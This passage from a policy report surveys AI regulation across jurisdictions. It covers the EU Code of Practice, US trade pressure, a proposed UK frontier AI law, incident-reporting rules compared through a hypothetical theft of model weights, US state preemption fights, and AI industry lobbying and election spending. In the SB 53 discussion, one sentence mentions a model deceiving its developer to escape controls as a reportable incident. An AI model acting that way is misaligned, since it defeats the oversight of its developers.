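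It is also hard to tell how much the EU has changed what developers do. Several signatories had published safety policies before the Code existed, and California now has its own law on frontier models. A developer that tests for biological risks in 2026 might be following the Code, Californian law or its own policy. Lancieri and colleagues consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments now treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect states to insist on their own rules on the issues that matter most to them and to cooperate only where the gains are clear.

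### American pressure on foreign digital rules

The US government has opposed foreign regulation of American technology companies with threats and, less often, action. Most of these disputes concern digital taxes, competition and online speech, but they also affect what other governments dare to do about AI.

The threats began in February 2025, early in President Trump's second term, when Vice President JD Vance said at an AI summit in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. Ten days later, a presidential memorandum raised the prospect of tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations burdened American firms.

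In April the US mission to the EU objected to the draft GPAI Code in a letter to the Commission. In August Trump threatened countries that had digital taxes or rules with higher tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports. The threat linked a country's power to regulate AI to its access to the hardware. In December the US Trade Representative named European companies, including the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions if the EU kept regulating American ones.

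The US government also used trade pressure in several cases. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In July the US government opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered digital trade and electronic payments. It also imposed an additional 40 percent tariff on many Brazilian goods, mainly over the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro but partly over Brazilian orders to American social media companies.

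In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor speech. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the Digital Services Act.

None of these measures was a response to the AI Act's duties on GPAI models. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court also weakened the threat of sudden tariffs by ruling that the emergency law used to impose the Brazilian tariff did not authorise tariffs. The president can still impose tariffs under other laws, for example after a trade investigation like the one into Brazil.

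Canada and the EU responded differently. Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, so it stood to lose far more than the tax could raise. The EU fined Apple, Meta, Google and X in 2025 despite the threats, and it published the GPAI Code about two months late. But one cannot tell from these fines how many cases the Commission chose not to open.

In 2026 the US government also resisted international AI rules, arguing that they would hold back innovation. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, promised to keep seeking an agreement and enforcing the EU's own law. After Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global AI governance with American legislators, but said it would take time.

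### Leicht's case against regulating from outside

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that middle powers can do little to control how American and Chinese companies develop frontier models. He argues that a market-access rule is in practice a development rule if a company must change its development to enter a vital market, though supporters sometimes say such rules only set conditions for sale. Forcing that change, he says, is the purpose of a Brussels effect. The US government is therefore likely to treat such a rule as foreign control over American industry.

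Leicht accepts that the Code's safety chapter is an effective way to apply the AI Act, but he sees a political weakness in it. Companies can go along with light duties, but once a duty becomes a real burden, a frontier developer can ask Washington for help and use its own economic importance to Europe to get around the Code. The EU's success in obtaining documents would then be little evidence of whether it could make a company delay a profitable model.

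Leicht also thinks the conditions for a Brussels effect are gone. Rules that influence foreign companies through the market work best when few politicians are paying attention, because mid-level officials can agree on technical details and companies build their systems around the rules before opposition forms. The GDPR benefited from this. AI is now a prominent political issue, and each new European technology rule meets resistance earlier. He doubts that even a Democratic administration would invite Europe to keep regulating American AI companies.

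Leicht also worries that if a middle power uses its limited influence over the United States on frontier rules, it will have less left for trade and defence. He would rather governments prepare for AI-enabled crime and terrorism, protect their economies and invest in defensive technology.

An older paper, *Middle powers in AI governance*, argues that market-access rules can shape developers' practice worldwide if they are reasonable enough to follow and several middle powers adopt them together. This fits the worked example, in which rules that cost less to follow and a larger combined market both made compliance more likely. But it does not answer Leicht's point about retaliation. A group of countries can withstand more pressure than one, but Washington can also offer individual members better terms for leaving.

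Schwab and colleagues reply that nobody could properly test Leicht's argument, because existing surveys listed countries' AI laws without recording whom those laws bound and how strongly. Their own mapping supports part of his case. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions they studied legally requires the company that built a model to evaluate it.

They also argue that rules on development and rules on use cannot easily replace each other. For example, a developer's choice of training data and safety training largely determines whether a model can generate sexual images of children, and every product built on the model inherits that ability. Kenya can punish people who make such images, but it cannot remove the ability from a closed model it does not control. Leicht's defensive measures would reduce the damage from some misuse, but companies abroad and their home governments would still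 decide what the model can do.

The first months of enforcement are weak evidence for either side. The AI Office has questioned two leading American developers about incidents that embarrassed them, which is more than one might expect from Leicht's argument. But answering questions is a small burden for a large company. A better test would be an order to delay or withdraw a commercially important model over the US government's objections.

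Leicht's argument is strongest for a small country acting alone and for expensive duties. It is weaker for duties that companies already largely meet, such as publishing a safety policy. An outside regulator can still make it harder for a company to drop such a promise when competition increases.

### A British law designed to have effects abroad

Britain has a smaller market than the EU, and British governments have discussed a law on frontier AI since 2024 without passing one. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024) propose a way to write the law that takes Britain's smaller market into account. Their paper, *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, comes from a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

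Caputo and colleagues argue that a domestic law can influence foreign companies without claiming wide powers over them. Other governments might copy a good British law, and companies might apply British requirements elsewhere, which the paper calls a "London Effect". Besides its market, Britain can offer the AI Security Institute, which has the technical staff to test frontier models. When they made the proposal, Caputo and colleagues considered the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, the world leader in this work.

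For foreign developers, Britain would normally accept credible safety assurances from regulators in other countries. If the EU had already examined a model, for example, British officials could rely on that work instead of repeating it. In the worked example, a company that would leave a market worth 150 to avoid a compliance cost of 200 might stay if it could pay 20 to have Britain recognise tests it has already passed elsewhere.

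The arrangement depends on other regulators doing good work and sharing their findings with Britain. The AI Office can evaluate models, but a company may object if the office passes on trade secrets. If the foreign regulator knows only what the developer declared about itself, Britain will lack the same information. Caputo and colleagues acknowledge that no state alone can build an international system of evaluators.

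They would therefore keep an emergency power. A clause in the law would cover any developer whose models might cause "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" in Britain, even if the developer had no office there. Lawyers call this effects-based jurisdiction. The words "substantial" and "foreseeable" are meant to stop British officials from claiming authority over every model in the world.

Such a clause would settle some arguments about whether British law applies, like the one Clearview and the UK regulator have fought in tribunals for years. It would not by itself make a foreign company obey. Britain could fine a developer with an office in London or stop British firms from buying its model, but it would need American help to stop a training run in Texas.

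Developers of open-weight models are even harder to bind, because they can publish weights without having any British customers. Caputo and colleagues suggest offering these developers free evaluations and safety certificates to encourage them to take part. A small developer might welcome a test it could not afford, and a certificate could help it win customers. But participation would remain voluntary, so a developer that expected to fail could publish its weights without a test.

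## How rules differ between and within countries, and what that costs

The proposed British law would rely on regulators in other countries to examine foreign models. Few of those regulators could help, because most countries without a frontier developer have written a lot about AI safety but made little of it compulsory.

### What twenty jurisdictions have on paper

In August 2026, Schwab and colleagues published a survey of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil and Kenya. The survey covers only laws, official guidance, national strategies and bills up to 30 July that define general-purpose AI or deal with dangers specific to it. It leaves out defence and national security.

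Schwab and colleagues looked for rules in four areas: risk assessment (identifying dangers to a whole sector or society); evaluation (testing a model or checking its developer's claims about it); bans on dangerous uses or abilities, with the means to detect breaches; and reporting of serious incidents.

Most inventories of AI law list only the rules that exist, so a country with no rule looks the same as a country nobody checked. Schwab and colleagues recorded a "confirmed absence" when they had completed a set search of official sources and found no rule in an area. Outside experts reviewed the findings for each jurisdiction. Their dataset contains 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. A better search could still overturn some absences, since the team relied on AI-assisted translation for Arabic, German, Hebrew and Korean texts.

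Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions address at least three of the four areas (fifteen, according to the paper's conclusion). But only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22 percent, are binding law. The EU and Brazil together have 44 of the binding provisions, and about half of the jurisdictions have none of their own.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force", meaning that governments write about similar subjects in similar vocabulary but differ on whether anyone has to comply and what happens if they don't. For example, sixteen jurisdictions have 136 provisions on evaluation, of which six are binding. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and most name a type of test without defining what counts as a pass.

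South Korea may be an exception to the paper's finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The paper's summary mentions no exception, but another passage counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI Framework Act as such a requirement.

Britain has 44 provisions, more than any other jurisdiction outside the EU except Australia. The twelve binding ones are all in two laws on online safety and crime, and none applies to developers of general-purpose models. The AI Security Institute tests models that companies choose to submit but cannot order changes to them. Eleven jurisdictions have an evaluation body of some kind, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds.

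Kenya covers all four areas but has no binding rules. A 2026 Kenyan bill would require developers to assess and test their models, and Brazil, Chile and Nigeria have drafted similar bills. The four bills' rules would be among the strictest in the survey, but none of the bills had passed by the end of July.

Counting binding rules can understate how much governments achieve. Japan has none, but an expert told the researchers that Japanese companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Banks in the United Arab Emirates risk their licences if they ignore central bank guidance. The comparison also favours the EU somewhat, because Schwab and colleagues based their categories partly on the AI Act.

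### One incident under three sets of rules

In a hypothetical case, a Californian company discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. Two weeks later, criminals use the stolen model to shut down the computers of a hospital in Germany and a bank in South Korea. A patient in the hospital dies. The company sells the model in all three places, used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it and has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

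California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls can count before anyone is hurt, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

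The company therefore does not have to tell California about the theft when it discovers it. Once it learns that the theft led to a death, it has 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

EU rules apply earlier. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but its definition of a serious incident nearly always requires actual harm. The Code goes further. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the theft of model weights among the incidents that signatories must report, with a deadline of five days.

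After the attack, the company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), and ten days to report the death. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that the theft alone was not a serious incident.

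South Korea's binding AI law has a compute threshold but no channel for reporting incidents. The only reporting duty that Schwab and colleagues found is in guidelines for the financial sector, which are voluntary and set no penalty. Under these guidelines, the bank should immediately tell its financial supervisor about an AI incident that could threaten the financial system, even if no harm has happened yet. The Californian company does not have to report to anyone in South Korea, although a draft rule under consultation in the summer of 2026 could change that.

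| Event | California | EU | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, nobody hurt | No report | Developer reports within 5 days under the Code | No report |
| Hospital and bank shut down | No report unless someone is hurt or the damage is catastrophic | Developer reports within 2 days if this seriously disrupts critical infrastructure | Bank reports "immediately" if the financial system is at risk |
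| Patient dies | Developer reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Developer reports within 10 days | No AI-specific report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### Which differences matter

Once the patient has died, the differences between the Californian and European rules are mostly paperwork. The company can meet the shorter deadline and send much the same facts to both authorities, so both find out, though reporting twice takes staff time.

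The EU is trying to reduce such duplication within its own law. The AI Act has a separate reporting rule for companies that sell high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software, though many of these companies already report to another regulator. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* lists the rule's deadlines as 15, 10 or 2 days. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company with an equivalent duty under another law, such as cybersecurity law, would use the AI Act's channel only for violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

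The different treatment of the theft matters because California would not have required a report in the two weeks before the attack, when hospitals and banks could have strengthened their defences if warned. SB 53 lists the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients of a filed report, but does not mention foreign governments. The South Korean bank would therefore have to rely on a warning from the company or from European officials.

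Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that some events should trigger a report before anyone is hurt. A developer may know that its model's weights have been stolen but be unable to see what the thieves do with them. If it has to wait for evidence of harm, the report may come too late or never. The World Health Organization's rules already address a similar problem in health by requiring governments to report even a single case of smallpox.

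Gomez and colleagues drew up eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applied them to ten cases, some real and some constructed. Five met the standard for escalation, and two led to a lower-level alert. They used the results to look for weaknesses in the EU and Californian laws.

Both laws deal poorly with harm that builds up from many small events. At its peak, xAI's Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexual images an hour. One image might not count as a serious incident, but thousands an hour do great harm, and neither law requires developers to count them together. European financial rules, by contrast, require banks to group computer failures that share a cause. A high threshold can also exclude moderate harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that causes psychological harm among 10,000 users but falls below California's catastrophic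 level.

Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of the twenty jurisdictions. The EU Code defines a near miss as a serious incident that could have happened but did not. Under the Code, the developer decides whether a near miss undermines its safety case enough to tell the AI Office.

Every reporting duty in the survey also covers only what the reporting organisation controls. If the same fault appeared in models from three developers, each would file its own report, and no authority is responsible for combining them. Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions on reporting and 78 cases where they confirmed there was none. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a separate assessment of 24 countries, found that fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

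Whether these duties apply can depend on how much compute was used in training. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have systemic risk in the EU, but it falls below the thresholds in California and South Korea. South Korea also requires a model to be state of the art and to meet a severity test. The developer of such a model might have to report its theft to the EU, but California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report even an incident that killed people.

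### American states against the federal government

The three American states with laws on frontier models, California, New York and Illinois, all use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. An earlier version of New York's law tied safety incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final version adopts California's definition, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). For a frontier developer, the state rules are therefore more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests.

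State laws on the use of AI vary more. Colorado has a law on automated decisions, California has its own rules on them, and Illinois has changed its human rights law to cover AI. A company that sells software for screening job applicants may have to meet different requirements in each state.

The federal government wants to preempt, or override, many of these laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a conflicting state law. But Congress has to pass such a law, and its members have not agreed on one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

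President Trump tried another route that December, with an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked two federal agencies to consider national policies that could override state rules. According to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025), California had the most to lose because it had passed more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state.

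The order did not cancel any state law. Six months later, state lawmakers were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026).

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has opposed each federal attempt to override state AI laws since December 2025. It contends that neither a president nor an agency can erase those laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The argument is strongest against the order itself, because a president cannot repeal a state law. A federal agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency the necessary power, so the dispute over agencies is about how much power Congress gave them.

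The Justice Department can also ask a court to strike down a state law under the Constitution. It could argue that the law burdens trade between states too heavily, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it rejected a challenge to California's conditions on the sale of pork, most of which comes from other states. It could also argue that the law forces companies to say things they don't want to say. That argument may work better against rules on disclosure or on what a model tells its users.

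The main court fight concerns Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* called the test case in October 2026. Colorado passed a law in 2024 to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending, and Trump singled it out for criticism in his order. A ruling on such a law might have little bearing on SB 53, because a duty to prevent discrimination raises different legal questions from a duty to report an accident.

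In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed that Congress override state AI laws for three years, as part of a wider plan described in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). The override would cover state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would probably affect SB 53 more than state rules on how employers use AI.

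Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, so state laws remained in place. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) argues that the Democrats' victory in the November elections will not end the differences between states but could lead to a federal standard. AI companies have put money into election campaigns because they have an interest in the outcome.

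### The sovereignty problem inside one country

Colorado's position resembles Kenya's in some ways. Its residents use models that companies build in California. Colorado can regulate the employers and hospitals that use these models, but it has far less control over how developers train them. The laboratories are in California, so a Californian law on development can protect people in Colorado who had no say in it.

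But Colorado has remedies that Kenya lacks. Its voters elect members of Congress, who can help write a rule for the developers. If a Colorado court awards damages to an injured patient, courts in California must generally enforce the judgment. The federal government also has authority over both states and can settle the conflict, while no government has such authority over Kenya and the United States.

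Congress could use that power to make rules uniform without protecting anyone. If it cancelled SB 53's reporting duty and did not replace it, no state would have a rule on stolen weights. People abroad would also be worse off. A German hospital benefits somewhat from California's safety duties but has even less influence over Congress than a Colorado hospital.

California has used the same power against its own cities. According to LegiPlex's *Senate Bill No. 53*, SB 53 blocks local rules on frontier developers if they were adopted after 1 January 2025. The state therefore accepts the argument for a single rule when it sets that rule. But California imposed its own duties on developers when it blocked local rules, whereas Congress could override state rules without imposing any.

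### What the differences cost

Few people have measured what conflicting AI rules cost. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that large companies can pay for separate compliance teams, while mid-sized ones have to leave some markets or risk breaking the rules. It offers no figures for AI. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* makes the same argument about small firms, also without figures.

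Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites when the EU began to enforce its data protection law, the GDPR, in 2018. In the following week, the websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for their EU visitors. They tended to keep the largest suppliers, which made the supplier market 17 percent more concentrated. This supports the claim that regulation can favour big companies, but the study measured the effect of one strict law, and several conflicting laws could have a different effect.

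Repeating an assessment in each country takes a larger share of revenue from a small company than from a large one. Suppose a company sells in six countries, and each requires a separate assessment that costs $500,000. The total of $3 million is 6 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $50 million, and 0.03 percent for one that earns $10 billion. If the six countries accepted a single assessment, the small company would save 5 percent of its revenue.

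This argument is weak for frontier developers. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, and the $3 million would be 0.6 percent of revenue at that threshold. Anthropic spends more than $3 million on compute every hour. The burden falls mainly on companies such as the Indian maker of the medical app, which may need approval in every country where it sells.

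Governments also spend money duplicating each other's work. If twenty countries each want to test the same model, they need twenty teams, and people who can test frontier models are scarce and expensive.

Differing rules could also encourage regulatory arbitrage, in which companies move to places with weaker rules. United Nations University warns that avoiding safety rules could become a competitive advantage. But so far, most of the leading American developers have stayed in California, which has one of the stricter laws. Skilled staff and investors probably matter more to them than the cost of filing reports.

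The gaps in safety coverage could cost far more than the paperwork, but nobody can reliably estimate how much. If an early warning about stolen model weights prevented one large attack on hospitals, the savings could cover the cost of many years of duplicate reports.

### What the differences are good for

Different rules can serve as an experiment. The EU can fine developers that fail to report an incident. India's guidelines propose a national incident database without the threat of penalties, in the hope that companies will be more open. In a few years, researchers could compare how many useful reports each approach produces. The comparison would require some common definitions, so that both governments count the same kinds of incident.

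Governments can also fit their own rules to local problems without waiting for other countries to agree. Brazil has rules on synthetic material in election campaigns. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells banks to report suspicions involving deepfakes. In Chile, a consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI, and an expert told Schwab and colleagues that chatbots on the country's commercial websites now do so.

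A mistake in a common rule affects everyone who shares it. Maldonado finds no strong technical basis for the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. When the Biden administration first used it in 2023, no model had reached it, and Epoch AI expects more than 200 models to exceed it by 2030. The threshold can also miss dangerous models, such as a small one distilled from a larger one.

New York's law originally covered distilled models, but lawmakers removed that part in March 2026 when they adopted California's wording. The change gave developers a single definition to follow in both states, but it also removed a protection for New Yorkers. The House draft would use the same threshold for the whole country. The EU could still regulate some of the models that American law did not cover, because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models individually.

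These advantages are greatest for rules about how AI is used. If Chile and Brazil treat chatbots differently, each mostly bears the consequences of its own choice. But when model weights are stolen or a model helps criminals break into computers, a weak rule in one country exposes people everywhere to harm, including those who never agreed to the experiment.

### Accepting fragmentation or connecting the rules

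The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that 2025 ended hope of a coherent global system, and that summits or broad international frameworks may not produce one for a long time. In this view, the important decisions will be made where organisations use AI, such as in banks that decide on loans or laboratories that develop diagnostic tests, and companies that learn to work under different rules will shape what happens next.

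The rector of United Nations University, Tshilidzi Marwala, also thinks a single global regulator is unlikely, because governments will insist on national control over such an important technology. But he thinks fragmentation will reduce trust and divide the world into countries that control AI and countries that follow other people's rules. He instead proposes interoperability, in which governments would keep their own laws but agree on which risks are unacceptable, base their rules on shared technical standards and recognise each other's safety checks. He compares this to the standard shipping container and to the Basel Accords, which partly aligned banking rules.

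As the Council on Foreign Relations suggests, hospital and banking regulators know their own fields and can act without a global agreement. But good practice in a hospital cannot stop an AI developer from losing its model weights or show what happened during training. For those problems, regulators in different countries need to exchange information.

Marwala acknowledges a weakness in his plan, much of which relies on standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). If only a few rich countries and companies take part in these bodies' work, a poor country that adopts their standards will again follow rules that others wrote.

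### How mutual recognition would work

Countries can recognise each other's checks in two ways. They can keep different rules but trust each other's testers, so a laboratory in Japan could certify that a model meets European requirements. Or they can decide that another country's rules offer equivalent protection, so a model that meets Japanese requirements would need no further test in Europe.

Governments would first have to agree on what a model evaluation should measure and what result counts as a pass. Each would then name the bodies it trusts to run the evaluation, and the other governments would check that those bodies are competent. A developer would have its model tested once and keep an auditable record of how it trained, tested and monitored the model, which Marwala calls a "governance passport". Other regulators would accept the record, but they could ask about local problems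 it did not cover, such as whether the model gives safe medical advice in Swahili. They would also need the right to withdraw recognition if a tester did poor work.

Agreements between pairs of governments would soon become unmanageable, because twenty jurisdictions would need 190 of them for each to recognise all the others. With a common standard, each would have to join only one arrangement.

Völkerrechtsblog suggests using the EU's rules on personal data transfers as a model. If the European Commission decides that a foreign country protects data adequately, companies can send data there without special safeguards. The Commission makes this decision unilaterally, but the EU's top court can overturn it. The court struck down arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, mainly because of American surveillance, and thousands of companies had to find another legal basis for their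 transfers.

SB 53 contains a small version of the idea. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal rule, and California will treat following it as compliance and breaking it as a violation of state law. The Office must end the arrangement if the federal rule becomes too weak. This would remove duplicate reports without the loss of protection that preemption could cause.

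Recognition is safest when the authority accepting a report has the less demanding rule. In the invented case, California could accept the reports the company had already written for the EU's AI Office, since the EU Code covers both the theft and the death. If the EU accepted only what California requires, it would not learn of the theft until someone was hurt. But SB 53 lets California accept only federal rules in place of its own, so the state would have to change the law before it could treat a European report as compliance.

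Most countries in the survey also have few precise requirements for others to recognise. Most define the models they cover with a general description rather than a compute threshold, which governments could align by agreeing on a number. Their testing rules rarely set a pass mark. A certificate from a country without one would show that someone had tested the model, but not that it was safe.

Incident reports would be easier to start with, because governments can exchange facts before they agree on a safety standard. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has proposed a common reporting framework with 29 criteria. Kenya has promised a reporting channel but has not set one up. If it recorded incidents under the same categories of harm as the EU Code, it could send them to the AI Office, which can demand answers from a developer that Kenya cannot reach. But Kenya would have no power to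 make the AI Office act, and Schwab and colleagues caution that the better-resourced side in such partnerships tends to set the agenda and methods.

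## How AI companies shape national policy

Governments that write rules for frontier models get much of their information from the companies that build those models. The companies also lobby officials, fund election campaigns and make promises that later become law. Records of spending and meetings show that a company had a chance to influence a decision, but rarely that it changed the decision, because officials often have their own reasons for doing what a company wants.

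### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

Companies in the United States must report each quarter what they spend on lobbying the federal government. The money pays lobbyists to meet legislators and officials, explain how a bill would affect the company and often suggest different wording. The table combines figures from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025) with later ones from Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

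| Company | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.8 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $3.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $2 million | about $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | no figure | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, 111 of them working for Alphabet. The bigger companies' totals also cover privacy, digital taxes and other subjects. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from lobbying on AI alone in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026).

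Meta again spent the most on lobbying among the large technology companies between July and September 2026, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier and 23 percent more than in the previous quarter, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The quarterly increase implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million from April to June, but Issue One's figures for them add up to only $4.4 million. The two organisations evidently count differently, so their totals should not be mixed.

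These lobbying sums are tiny for a frontier developer. Anthropic spent less on lobbying in the second quarter than it now spends on compute in an hour.

Anthropic's experience that quarter also shows that access to officials does not guarantee favorable policy. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that the company lobbied on export controls, among other subjects, and that its lobbyists met officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to block the company's two newest models. Lobbying may have helped to end the order after 18 days, but the disclosures don't show whether it did.

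Companies have other ways to win goodwill. Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for President Trump's White House ballroom, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Trump's political action committee, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Some companies also hired people close to the administration.

In December 2025 Trump signed the order against state AI laws. Raw Story reports that Beckel of Issue One described it as "basically delivering to the AI industry what it wants". Industry money may have bought the order, but an administration already hostile to regulation might have signed it anyway. The industry does not always get what it wants from Congress, where the Senate had already rejected a moratorium on state rules despite support from much of the industry.

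Companies that lobby in Brussels declare their yearly lobbying spending in the EU's Transparency Register. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, added up the declarations in October 2025 and found that the digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying, about a third more than in 2023. Meta declared the most, €10 million, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon declared about €7 million each. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the European Parliament has members. The companies report these figures themselves, and the figures cover all digital policy, not just AI.

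China publishes no comparable records, so nobody can say from public figures how much Alibaba or Moonshot spends to influence Beijing.

### Money in the 2026 midterm elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Two networks of super PACs with opposite aims spent money from the AI industry on the November 2026 congressional elections.

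The super PAC Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and the Brockmans are also among its largest donors, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), reports that the group also aims to punish lawmakers who push for state AI rules.

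Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave Public First $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Anthropic has also given millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on frontier models and ran in a Democratic congressional primary in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

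AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Before the general election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. Spending on a candidate who will win anyway cannot change who sits in Congress, but it may make the winner more willing to talk to the donor.

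The networks did badly in the close races where they backed candidates. Two committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

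Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) is more pessimistic. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies and individuals to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors, and argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The November results so far offer little support for that claim. But election results would not show whether the spending deters legislators. A state legislator who saw $8 million spent on defeating Bores might decide, without leaving any record, not to sponsor a similar bill.

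Voters also need to know who funds political spending. Leading the Future, an AI super PAC network, sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this breaks federal disclosure rules, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The network did not respond to questions about the payments.

### What companies let outsiders see

A law that applies once a model becomes dangerous needs someone to measure the danger, but the companies that develop frontier models hold most of the evidence.

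Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In a public report in August 2026, the company put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in a private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just under double. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be more than double.

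The public knows about the private version because Anthropic gave access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

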